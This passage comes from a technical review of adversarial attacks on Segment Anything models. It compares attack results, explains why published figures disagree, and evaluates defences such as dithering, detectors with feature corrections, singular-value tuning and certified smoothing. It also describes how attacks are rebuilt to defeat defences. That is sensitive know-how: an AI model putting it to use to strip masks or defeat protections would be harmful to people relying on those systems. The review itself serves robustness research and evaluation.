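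Boxes explain more of the gap, because they resist attacks computed for clicks, but they can't explain all of it either. If Lu and colleagues gave all eight prompts equal weight, the clicks must have averaged at least 49%, still five times the original figure, even if every box produced a perfect mask.

Lu and colleagues ran four times as many steps, which should have had the opposite effect. The encoder is also an unlikely explanation, because in Qiao and colleagues' tests at this budget, the attack removed masks from ViT-B at least as easily as from ViT-H.

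The remaining explanations are the choice of masks and the way Lu and colleagues ran the attack, and both are guesses. A random click usually lands on something large, whereas the UAD test gives equal weight to each of the roughly 99 masks in a picture, many of them small. A mask that covers 0.1% of the picture has a 67% chance of receiving none of 400 random clicks, so the attack may never have targeted it directly. For a mask that covers 1%, the chance is 2%.

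Lu and colleagues describe the number of clicks in the attack as "usually large, e.g. 400" but don't say how many they used. Shen and colleagues provide independent evidence that the method works on clicks. Their grid version left less than 2% of the overlap on ViT-B, though only for clicks inside the attacked rectangle. The 68.1% figure has no independent support. Liu and colleagues report the same figure, but they probably copied it.

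### The same ten masks, scored twice

A made-up street scene shows how much the choice of masks can matter. It has ten masks, and the attack removes the two large ones but does little to the eight small ones:

| Masks | Share of the picture, each | IoU after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sky and road | 40% | 0 |
| Eight windows and signs | 1% | 0.85 |

If every mask counts equally, the mIoU is 8 × 0.85 / 10 = 0.68. If the tester instead clicks at random and ignores clicks that hit no mask, 80 out of every 88 counted clicks land on the sky or the road. The expected score is then 8 × 0.85 / 88 = 0.08.

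These nearly match the two published scores for Attack-SAM, but only because the example's numbers were chosen to do so. Neither team reports results by mask size, but Lu and colleagues could check the explanation by sorting their existing scores by mask area.

### Feature attacks: 7% or 63%?

Box prompts could again explain part of the difference. If a feature attack left 7.3% for click prompts and didn't affect box prompts at all, the average over the eight prompts would be about 38%. Assuming no effect on box prompts is extreme, since Croce and Hein's examples show that their attack also spoils many box masks.

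Mask size probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Croce and Hein discarded every region below 900 pixels, about 0.3% of a picture at the 512×512 resolution they used. But in their examples, the masks that survived the attack tended to be large, so including more small masks should have made TAP look stronger.

SA-1B images are not especially hard to attack either. Xia and colleagues ran an ordinary feature attack on 500 of them, and 5% of the overlap remained on ViT-B, although they used SAM's automatic mode and a slightly larger budget.

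The best-supported explanation is that TAP, as Lu and colleagues ran it, was a weak feature attack. Without its guide map, Liu and colleagues' region-guided attack is presumably also untargeted, yet it left only 30% on the same 1,000 images with the same budget and number of steps. If both teams prompted SAM in the same way, two untargeted feature attacks can differ by more than 30 points on the same images.

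Croce and Hein also ran more steps and used APGD, which had outperformed ordinary PGD in earlier work. They didn't compare the two on SAM with the same loss and number of steps, so we don't know how much APGD contributed here.

### UAP-SAM2 on SAM 3: harmless or second best?

Wang and colleagues converted older attacks for SAM 3 to compare them with UCD. The team behind AdvPCS did the same in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*. Three of the rivals appear in both papers:

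| | UCD test: mask AP | Share of clean score | AdvPCS test: mIoU on images | Share of clean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.4% | 100% | 81.7% | 100% |
| DarkSAM | 59.5% | 100% | 74.3% | 91% |
| S-RA | 58.5% | 98% | 23.0% | 28% |
| UAP-SAM2 | 56.8% | 96% | 11.6% | 14% |

The two versions of UAP-SAM2 must have done very different amounts of damage, because the difference in metrics can't explain the gap between the results. If the average IoU is 11.6%, no more than 23% of the masks can have an IoU of 0.5 or higher. Average precision gives no credit for a mask below that level, so it couldn't have stayed near 57% on the same outputs.

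The type of prompt doesn't explain the disagreement either. Wang and colleagues used only phrases, whereas the AdvPCS average also includes clicks and boxes. But for phrases alone, the AdvPCS team found that UAP-SAM2 lowered the result on video from 68.5% to 1.2%.

These differences remain:

| | UCD test | AdvPCS test |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 8/255 | 10/255 |
| Training pictures | 100 stills | 1,500 frames |
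| Updates | 200 | 22,500 |
| Test pictures | 100 from each of five datasets, drawn three times | 15 frames from each sampled video, four datasets |

The perturbation budget matters, since UCD works on SAM 3 at 8/255 but hardly at 4/255. UAP-SAM2 might have a similar threshold on SAM 3 between 8/255 and 10/255, but this is a guess. *Vanish into Thin Air* gives some reason to doubt it, reporting that UAP-SAM2 lowered the average mIoU on SAM 2 by 33% at only 4/255.

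Training length is a more likely explanation. The AdvPCS paper reports that its attack improves rapidly over the first few passes through the training frames and levels off after 15. A single pass is 1,500 updates, more than seven times the 200 that Wang and colleagues gave each attack. But 200 updates were enough to make UCD and UMI-GRAT highly effective, so short training must weaken some attacks much more than others. Training UAP-SAM2 for longer in Wang and colleagues' set-up, with everything else unchanged, would show whether training length explains the disagreement.

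The use of still images is a weaker explanation. UAP-SAM2 includes a loss that compares neighbouring video frames, which a collection of unrelated stills doesn't have, and Wang and colleagues don't describe how they handled this loss. But S-RA has no such loss, and its two results differ by almost as much.

### Rivals that a competitor converted

The two SAM 3 papers and *Vanish into Thin Air* all turn attacks designed for single images into universal ones. Summing the original loss over many images isn't enough to do this. S-RA needs a rectangle around an object, but the object's position changes from image to image. UAD warps each image to make its target, and a universal pattern has no single image to warp. The papers don't explain how they resolved these problems.

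The basic conversion can also fail on its own, as it did for Attack-SAM in *SAM Meets UAP*. So a poor score for a converted Attack-SAM is weak evidence about how well the original attack works.

All three teams gave every attack the same training settings and present this as fair. This stops a team from giving its own attack more computing time, but the shared settings suit the new attack. The UAP-SAM2 team chose its number of prompts and training passes from experiments on DAVIS, which is also one of its test datasets. The AdvPCS team likewise tuned its method on SA-CO. Neither team describes similar tuning for the competing attacks.

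Familiarity with a method might explain some of the disagreement. AdvPCS shares six of its eight authors with UAP-SAM2, so they presumably knew how to run UAP-SAM2 well, and their stronger result for it is the more believable one. But AdvPCS also shares six authors with DarkSAM, and it reports that DarkSAM is weak on SAM 3, where Shen, Liu and Ding's version did far more damage at the same budget.

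The strongest credible result for an attack at a given budget deserves more weight because it shows what the attack can do, and a weaker result may only mean that someone ran the attack badly. This rule favours the AdvPCS team's result for UAP-SAM2 and Shen, Liu and Ding's for DarkSAM. But a low score can also come from a mistake in the test, as EfficientSAM's almost constant scores in the region-attack experiments suggest, so it should be compared with a score on unattacked images from the same code.

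### Missing clean scores

Borrowing a clean score from another paper is risky. With one click on SA-1B images, Zhou and colleagues measured a clean score of 77%, Long and colleagues 32%, and Huang and colleagues 91%. Huang and colleagues used a larger encoder and a more lenient way of choosing among candidate masks, which explains at least part of the spread.

This matters for the 82% estimate in the UAD test. Long and colleagues' scores of 32% for clicks and 94% for boxes would give a clean average of 55%, which clearly doesn't fit that test because 68.1% remained even after Attack-SAM. Replacing their click score with Huang and colleagues' 91% gives an average of 92%. Attack-SAM may therefore have removed 14 points, 24 points or some other amount, and Lu and colleagues' results aren't enough to determine which.

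*Vanish into Thin Air* has a milder version of this problem. Its comparison of eight attacks has no row for clean images, though a separate chart shows that SAM 2 averages above 76% on them. Its "Box" columns are also easy to misread. According to the text, the main results for both kinds of prompt come from tests with clicks, so "box" refers to the prompt used to compute the perturbation, whereas in the AdvPCS paper it refers to the prompt used in the test.

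### How much can 100 images show?

Many of these tests use 100 images. In the UAD test, the IoU after Attack-SAM had a standard deviation of 28.7 points. With 100 independent masks and the same spread, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × 28.7 / √100, or about 6 points. Croce and Hein had 589 masks, which would reduce the margin to about 2 points if the masks were independent. But the masks came from 100 images with one perturbation each, so the true margin is probably between 2 and 6 points.

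The AdvPCS team's 15 frames per video have the same weakness. Frames from one video tend to show the same objects, so they add much less information than 15 unrelated photographs would.

Errors of this size are too small to account for the gap between 7% and 63%, but they make it hard to rank attacks two or three percentage points apart, such as UCD and UMI-GRAT. Testing both attacks on the same images cancels some of the noise.

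### A few masks gone, or all of them damaged?

An mIoU of 0.50 can mean that half the masks disappeared and the rest are perfect, or that every mask lost half its overlap. The difference matters a great deal to someone trying to hide a face.

Lu and colleagues give more detail than most because they also report the share of masks that fell below an IoU of 50% and below 10%. On SAM-B, TAP's mean IoU was less than five points below Attack-SAM's, but TAP pushed almost twice as many masks below an IoU of 10% (13.1% against 6.9%).

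The choice of metric can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. Adding momentum to UAD raised the mean on SAM-B from 51.5% to 56.0%, which makes the attack look weaker, but it also raised the share of masks below 10% from 20.8% to 21.5%, which makes it look slightly stronger. Momentum evidently did slightly more damage to some masks and much less to others.

Averages over different prompts hide differences too. UAP-SAM2's 11.6% on SAM 3 is the mean of seven scores, four below 5% and three between 19% and 26%.

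### What a comparable test would report

Researchers don't all have to use the same dataset or metric. To make their results comparable, they would need to report the following:

- The score before the attack and under random noise of the same strength, using the same code, masks and prompts.
- The overlap with both the model's own clean masks and the reference outlines.
- Separate results for clicks, boxes and phrases, with the rule for choosing among candidate masks.
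- The rule for selecting masks, and results for small, medium and large ones.
- The share of masks that are empty, below an IoU of 0.1 and below 0.5, as well as the mean.
- Results at several budgets, and with enough steps or training passes that more of them no longer help.
- A margin of error that treats each picture or video, rather than each mask or frame, as one observation.

Before adapting a rival attack, the team should reproduce its published score on the model it was designed for. They should then tune the adapted attack as carefully as their own method. DarkSAM, UAD, UAP-SAM2 and AdvPCS all have official public code, so nobody has to reimplement these attacks from a paper's description.

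## Which defences restore the masks?

A useful defence restores the masks on attacked images without degrading them on clean ones, and it still works when the attacker knows about it. Judging a defence takes three scores, all measured with it switched on. The first is on clean images, the second is under a fixed attack computed against the undefended model, and the third is under a rebuilt attack computed against the defended model.

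The third score matters most, because almost any change to the processing can upset a perturbation that was tuned without it. SAM's multi-crop setting, for instance, recovered several objects from attacked pictures until Croce and Hein included crops in their attack. With $T$ for a defence that alters the picture before the model sees it, the rebuilt attack solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; L\big(f(T(x+\delta), P),\, f(x, P)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

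In 2024, Shen and colleagues still listed adversarial training, input transformations and more robust architectures as future work for SAM. Several teams have since tried defences. Of the SAM-family defences described below, only a retrained output head for SAM 3 has all three scores.

### Cleaning the picture first

Pre-processing the image is the easiest defence to add because it needs no retraining. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* tested spatter, which covers the picture with simulated splashes, and a change in colour saturation on SAM 3 and SAM 3.1. As the severity increased, the clean mIoU fell from about 70% to 40%, while the attacked mIoU stayed below 15%. But neither operation is designed to remove a fine perturbation, so this is a weak test of pre-processing in general. Wang and colleagues left image corruptions out of their defence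 tests, arguing that they can lower clean performance too far to tell whether the defence works.

Better evidence comes from a different model. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, compared many transformations on DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, with a small added component that labels every pixel. The budget was 3/255, and the mIoU on VOC photographs was:

| Pre-processing | Clean | PGD | SIA |
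|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 10.5% | 21.3% |
| JPEG compression | 78.6% | 57.8% | 25.6% |
| Blur | 71.2% | 69.4% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion denoising, strong | 61.3% | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 73.0% | 71.0% | 60.8% |
| Dithering and blur | 72.1% | 71.4% | 64.6% |

SIA flips, rotates or resizes individual blocks in copies of the image and averages its gradients over those copies, so its perturbations tend to survive pre-processing. JPEG compression seems to be a decent defence against PGD but is nearly useless against SIA, even though SIA wasn't designed to withstand it.

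Dithering rounds every colour value to one of a few levels and spreads the rounding error to neighbouring pixels. With three levels (0, 127.5 and 255), a value of 100 becomes 127.5. The error is −27.5, and the standard method adds 7/16 of it to the next pixel on the right, so a value of 100 there becomes about 88 before it is rounded. This preserves the average brightness of an area, but rounding usually removes a change of 3 in a single value.

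Rounding has no useful gradient, so Belousov and colleagues built an attack that simulates the rounding but computes the gradient as if it hadn't happened. They tried ten variants, took the worst case and report that the defence remained robust. As they describe it, though, the attack simulates only the rounding and not the blur that follows. Blur is easy to differentiate through, so an attack that included it would be stronger, at least against the defence that combines dithering and blur. Blur alone also provides most of the protection against PGD, so it is hard to tell how much the dithering contributes.

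Blurring softens edges, so it might make SAM's masks less useful to people who need exact outlines. The results are still discouraging for the owner of a perturbed photograph, because a stranger who wants to cut someone out of the picture can blur it first.

Diffusion denoising, often called purification, adds noise to obscure the perturbation, then uses a generative model to remove both. In the table, its score hardly depends on the attack, but it lowers the score on clean pictures by 18 points. One reason is that purifying a clean picture can distort textures or make the key object vanish, as Park (2025) shows in *Adversarial Purification via Super Resolution and Diffusion*. In one example, a classifier that had recognised a bubble called it an obelisk after purification. If the object vanishes, the segmentation model can't restore its mask.

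Newer purifiers are designed to limit this damage. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) fine-tunes the purifier to preserve the relationships between patches of an image, but tests it on classification datasets such as CIFAR-100, whose images are 32 pixels wide. SAM's input has about a thousand times as many pixels, and a purifier for SAM would also have to keep object outlines in place.

### Detecting the attack and correcting the features

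*ForensicsSAM* (Peng, Tan and colleagues, 2025) puts its defence inside SAM's largest encoder. The model searches for forged regions in photographs and, unlike SAM, takes no prompts, but it inherits SAM's encoder and its weaknesses.

A small separate network, the detector, first estimates whether somebody has attacked the picture. If its score is above 0.5, it switches on a set of LoRA corrections in the encoder. Peng and colleagues train these corrections on pairs of clean and attacked pictures. With $F_i^c$ and $F_i^a$ for the clean and attacked features at five points in the encoder, the loss is

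$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \Big( \|F_i^a - F_i^c\|_2^2 + 1 - \cos(F_i^a, F_i^c) \Big)$$

The training does the opposite of a feature attack by minimising the distance from the clean features. The corrections can't do much harm to ordinary pictures as long as the detector correctly identifies them as clean, because the corrections then stay off. The detector was right on 99.8% of clean pictures.

The F1 score, which measures overlap with the forged region, was 0.753 on clean pictures. An attack at 8/255 lowered it to 0.246 without the corrections and to 0.660 with them. The training used a single attack method, but three others, including UMI-GRAT, did about as little damage when the corrections were applied.

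All these perturbations came from the original SAM encoder, so they are fixed attacks. Peng and colleagues also attacked the detector. Its accuracy stayed at 99.9%, and the F1 score on pictures with both perturbations was 0.649. That is surprising, because small networks of this type usually fail when an attacker has their gradients, and it would help to know how strong the attack was. The next test should be a single perturbation computed through the detector, the corrections and the decoder together. An attacker who gets past the detector switches the corrections off, so the score should then drop back towards 0.246.

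### Retuning 512 numbers in the encoder

Long and colleagues, whose shared-channel attack defeats both click and box prompts, also built a defence called Robust SAM. It changes only 512 parameters, all in the convolutional layers at the end of the encoder.

Singular value decomposition splits a layer's weight matrix $W$ into three factors:

$$W = U P V^T = \sum_i p_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern that the layer detects in its input, each $u_i$ is the pattern it outputs in response, and the singular value $p_i$ sets the strength of that response. Robust SAM freezes $u_i$ and $v_i$ and trains only the singular values.

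Suppose that a layer receives two features and responds to two patterns. One is their common level, with a strength of 3, and the other is the difference between them, with a strength of 2. The input and output patterns are the same. If training lowers the second strength from 2 to 0.5, the outputs change as follows:

| Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (5, 5) | (15, 15) | (15, 15) |
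| Attacked (7, 3) | (19, 11) | (16, 14) |
| Another clean picture (6, 4) | (17, 13) | (15.5, 14.5) |

The defence brings the attacked output much closer to the clean one without worsening the output for the first clean image. The output for the second clean image does get worse, because it depends on the pattern that the defence weakens. Training can't create new patterns, which limits both how much it can harm performance on clean images and how much robustness it can add.

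Long and colleagues trained these values on attacked pictures from VOC. In the table, each cell gives the mIoU of the original SAM and then that of Robust SAM, with attacks at 16/255:

| Test | VOC | COCO | SA-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, click | 53.5%, 71.3% | 38.1%, 54.8% | 32.0%, 28.7% |
| Clean, box | 87.1%, 80.9% | 78.8%, 64.2% | 94.0%, 74.0% |
| Click attack | 29.5%, 50.8% | 26.9%, 47.1% | 23.7%, 52.2% |
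| Box attack | 16.9%, 39.5% | 11.7%, 37.2% | 17.2%, 41.5% |
| Shared-channel attack | 6.4%, 35.0% | 5.9%, 29.6% | 8.1%, 36.0% |

The paper's headline claim is a gain of at least 15% in mIoU under attack. Its results show larger gains, from 20 to 30 percentage points, with the largest on DAVIS video frames.

The claim that the defence preserves performance on clean images is harder to accept. Box-prompt scores fall by 6 points on VOC, 15 on COCO and 20 on SA-1B. Click-prompt scores rise by 17 or 18 points on VOC and COCO, probably because VOC's masks cover whole objects and the tuning teaches SAM to select, for example, a whole man rather than his shirt. The same preference could explain some of the improvement under attack, but not all of it, since the attacked scores on SA-1B rise by 24 points or more while the clean click score there falls.

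Training so few parameters lowers scores on clean images less than the alternatives do. On SA-1B, LoRA, which trains 144,000 parameters, slightly outperformed Robust SAM under the click and box attacks, but it scored 58% with box prompts on clean images, compared with 74% for Robust SAM. MedSAM's approach, which retrains nearly all the weights, scored 8.6%.

The main results don't include an attack rebuilt on the tuned model, which would be a useful test because the transformer blocks are all unchanged and an attacker can distort their output exactly as in the original SAM. The 512 values only change how strongly the last layers pass the distortion on. An attacker could compute the gradient through these values to find the patterns that still get through, so the scores of 30% to 52% are best read as an upper limit.

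### Tuning on natural-looking adversarial images

*ASAM* (Li, Xiao and Tang, 2024) also tunes SAM on adversarial pictures, but makes them with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The method converts a photograph into the generator's internal code, then shifts this code in ten small steps in the direction that increases SAM's loss. The generator turns the result back into a picture. The limit on the shift applies to the code, so single pixels can change by far more than 8/255 while the picture still looks like a photograph.

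If the generator moves the edge of a dog by a few pixels, the original mask no longer fits, and SAM learns the wrong outline during training. Li and colleagues therefore add ControlNet, a component that feeds the mask to the generator so that objects keep their original shapes. They generated images this way from 1% of SA-1B and used them to tune SAM's output tokens, which make up about 0.001% of its parameters.

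With box prompts, mIoU rose on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.3 points. This modest gain in ordinary accuracy doesn't show whether the change protects against mask removal, because the paper reports no score under a small-norm attack, fixed or rebuilt. I wouldn't expect the change to help much, because the output tokens belong to the mask decoder and the encoder's features are exactly as easy to distort as before.

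When Li and colleagues instead used ordinary adversarial tuning, training SAM on PGD adversarial images, clean mIoU fell from 76.7% to 53.9% on one half of the datasets and from 75.8% to 56.2% on the other. They don't report how much robustness this added.

In this area, "robust" often means robust to fog, noise or darkness rather than to an attacker. Resistance to random damage is weak evidence that a model will resist an optimised attack. *GaRA-SAM* (Lee et al.), for example, improves SAM's IoU by up to 21.3 points over earlier work, but on a set of real degraded photographs. A 2024 model for degraded images is also called RobustSAM, the same name as the defence by Long and colleagues.

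### SAM 3: defences after the encoder

Wang and colleagues tested two defences on still pictures against UCD, their universal attack on SAM 3. The first asks for the same thing in four ways ("bus", "a photo of bus", "all bus", "the visible bus"), merges the answers and keeps a mask if its average score is high enough. The second freezes the image and text encoders and retrains the output head, including the layers for the presence score, on a mixture of clean and attacked pictures. Phrases for absent things stay in the training set, so the head can't succeed by simply raising every score. The mask average precision was:

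| Defence | Clean | Fixed attack | Rebuilt attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 18.7% | – |
| Four phrasings | 16.6% | 2.0% | Not reported |
| Retrained head | 60.6% | 20.8% | 32.3% |

Prompting with four different wordings is worse than using no defence. SAM 3 performs worse on clean images with this defence than on attacked images without it. The wording may be to blame, since SAM 3 is meant to be prompted with the name of an object, and "a photo of bus" arguably names a photograph. Better paraphrases might avoid the collapse, but they would all rely on the same distorted image features, so there is little reason to think that a vote among them would restore the bus mask.

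The retrained head keeps its precision on clean images and recovers two points under the fixed attack. But on the measure that also counts wrong answers about objects that aren't in the image, it scores slightly worse under attack than the original head (17.2 against 20.5).

The last figure in the table, 32.3%, reflects a poorly optimised attack rather than a stronger defence. An attacker who faces the retrained head can always reuse the old perturbation, which leaves 20.8%, so a properly optimised rebuilt attack must leave 20.8% or less. Starting from the old perturbation, running for longer and keeping the best result would fix the attack. Until someone does so, the evidence supports only that the retrained head keeps at most 20.8% against an informed attacker.

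For video, Wang and colleagues tried a filter that drops a tracked object unless its median score over recent frames is high and its mask overlaps the previous one. They repeated their test of SAM 3's memory, which scores only the clean frames after the attacked ones, with the filter switched on:

| Attacked frames | No filter: clean, attacked | Filter: clean, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5%, 43.5% | 31.4%, 28.9% |
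| 7 | 48.3%, 43.0% | 31.4%, 30.9% |
| 14 | 53.9%, 43.6% | 38.3%, 37.2% |

In every row, the attacked score is lower with the filter than without it, even though the filter makes the drop smaller. This is expected, because a filter of this sort can only delete masks. It might help against an attack that moves a mask to another object, since deleting the wrong mask is then an improvement, but it can't restore a missing mask.

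*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* also tests pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero, on SAM 3 and SAM 3.1. As the share of pruned weights rose from none to 60%, the clean mIoU on DAVIS fell from about 70% to below 5%, and the mIoU under attack stayed near zero throughout.

### Certified guarantees

The evidence for the defences above is only as strong as the attacks used to test them. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the model's output. For segmentation, the usual method is randomized smoothing, which *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) adapted to this task.

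The software makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh random noise to each and runs the model on all of them. If a pixel gets the same label in a large enough share of the copies, that label becomes the answer. Otherwise, as *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) explains, the model abstains for that pixel. With $\sigma$ for the strength of the noise and $\tau$ for the required share, the guarantee holds for every perturbation with

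$$\|\delta\|_2 \le R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The shares are estimates from a limited number of copies, and a picture has a great many pixels, so the method also has to correct for the chance that some of its guarantees are wrong.

The guarantee is limited because this formula measures a perturbation's size as the square root of the summed squared changes, not as the largest single change. With heavy noise ($\sigma = 0.5$) and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius $R$ is 0.34. A perturbation that changes each of the 3.1 million values in SAM's input by 8/255 has a size of about 56, roughly 165 times $R$. For a change spread evenly over the picture, the guarantee covers about 0.05/255 per value, a twentieth of the smallest step that an image file can store.

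Heavy noise also degrades masks on unattacked images. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) addresses this by using a diffusion model to denoise each noisy copy of the image before segmentation.

There seems to be no published certificate for a promptable segmentation model, although the method would suit one because each pixel has only two possible labels for a given click, in the mask or outside it. The software would have to fix in advance which of SAM's three candidate masks it certifies, because the noise could otherwise switch the output between a shirt and the man wearing it. A hundred noisy copies would need a hundred encoder passes, but only once per picture. Each further click would add only a hundred decoder passes, which take much less compute. Each certificate would cover one click and would not extend to a click beside it.

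### What a robust encoder would cost

Most of these results suggest defending the image encoder, since the masks for every prompt depend on its features. Defences applied after the encoder have to work with features the attack has already corrupted. Qin and colleagues call SAM's weaknesses a "single-point risk" for everything built on it. For the same reason, one repair to SAM could benefit many models.

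The standard repair is adversarial training. One way to write it for an encoder, with $\phi$ for the original and $\phi'$ for the new one, is

$$\min_{\phi'} \; \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi'(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|_2^2 \Big]$$

The inner part is a feature attack, recomputed at every step against the current encoder, which is the main advantage over tuning on a stored set of attacked pictures. The outer part retrains the encoder to produce the same features for the attacked picture as the original encoder produced for the clean one. This needs no masks or prompts, and the existing mask decoder should still work because the target is the original features.

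*LORE* (2025) adds a constraint for general-purpose image encoders that keeps the new encoder's features close to the old ones, and reports better robustness with minimal loss of clean accuracy. No published work seems to do the same for the full encoder of SAM, SAM 2 or SAM 3 and also report results against a rebuilt attack.

A rough calculation suggests that full adversarial training of a model like SAM would take a manageable amount of computation, although Long and colleagues say it would take too much. Xia and colleagues needed about 0.32 seconds to run an ordinary ten-step attack on one picture. At that rate, attacking 1% of SA-1B, or 110,000 pictures, takes about ten hours on a single graphics card, and attacking all 11 million takes about a thousand. Training would need several passes, and larger encoders are slower. For comparison, Peng and colleagues used roughly 58 card-hours for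 their detector and corrections. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, a university group could fine-tune on a subset.

The loss of accuracy on clean images is probably the bigger obstacle. In Li and colleagues' tests, tuning on PGD adversarial images lowered SAM's accuracy by about 20 points. Robust SAM, which changes only 512 parameters, lost as much with box prompts on SA-1B. Few people who use SAM to label data or edit photographs would accept that loss for protection against an attack they may never meet. A hospital might, but it would also have to retrain its own model. LoRA corrections made for the old encoder may not suit the new one, and a model that already contains the old encoder stays vulnerable until somebody replaces that encoder.
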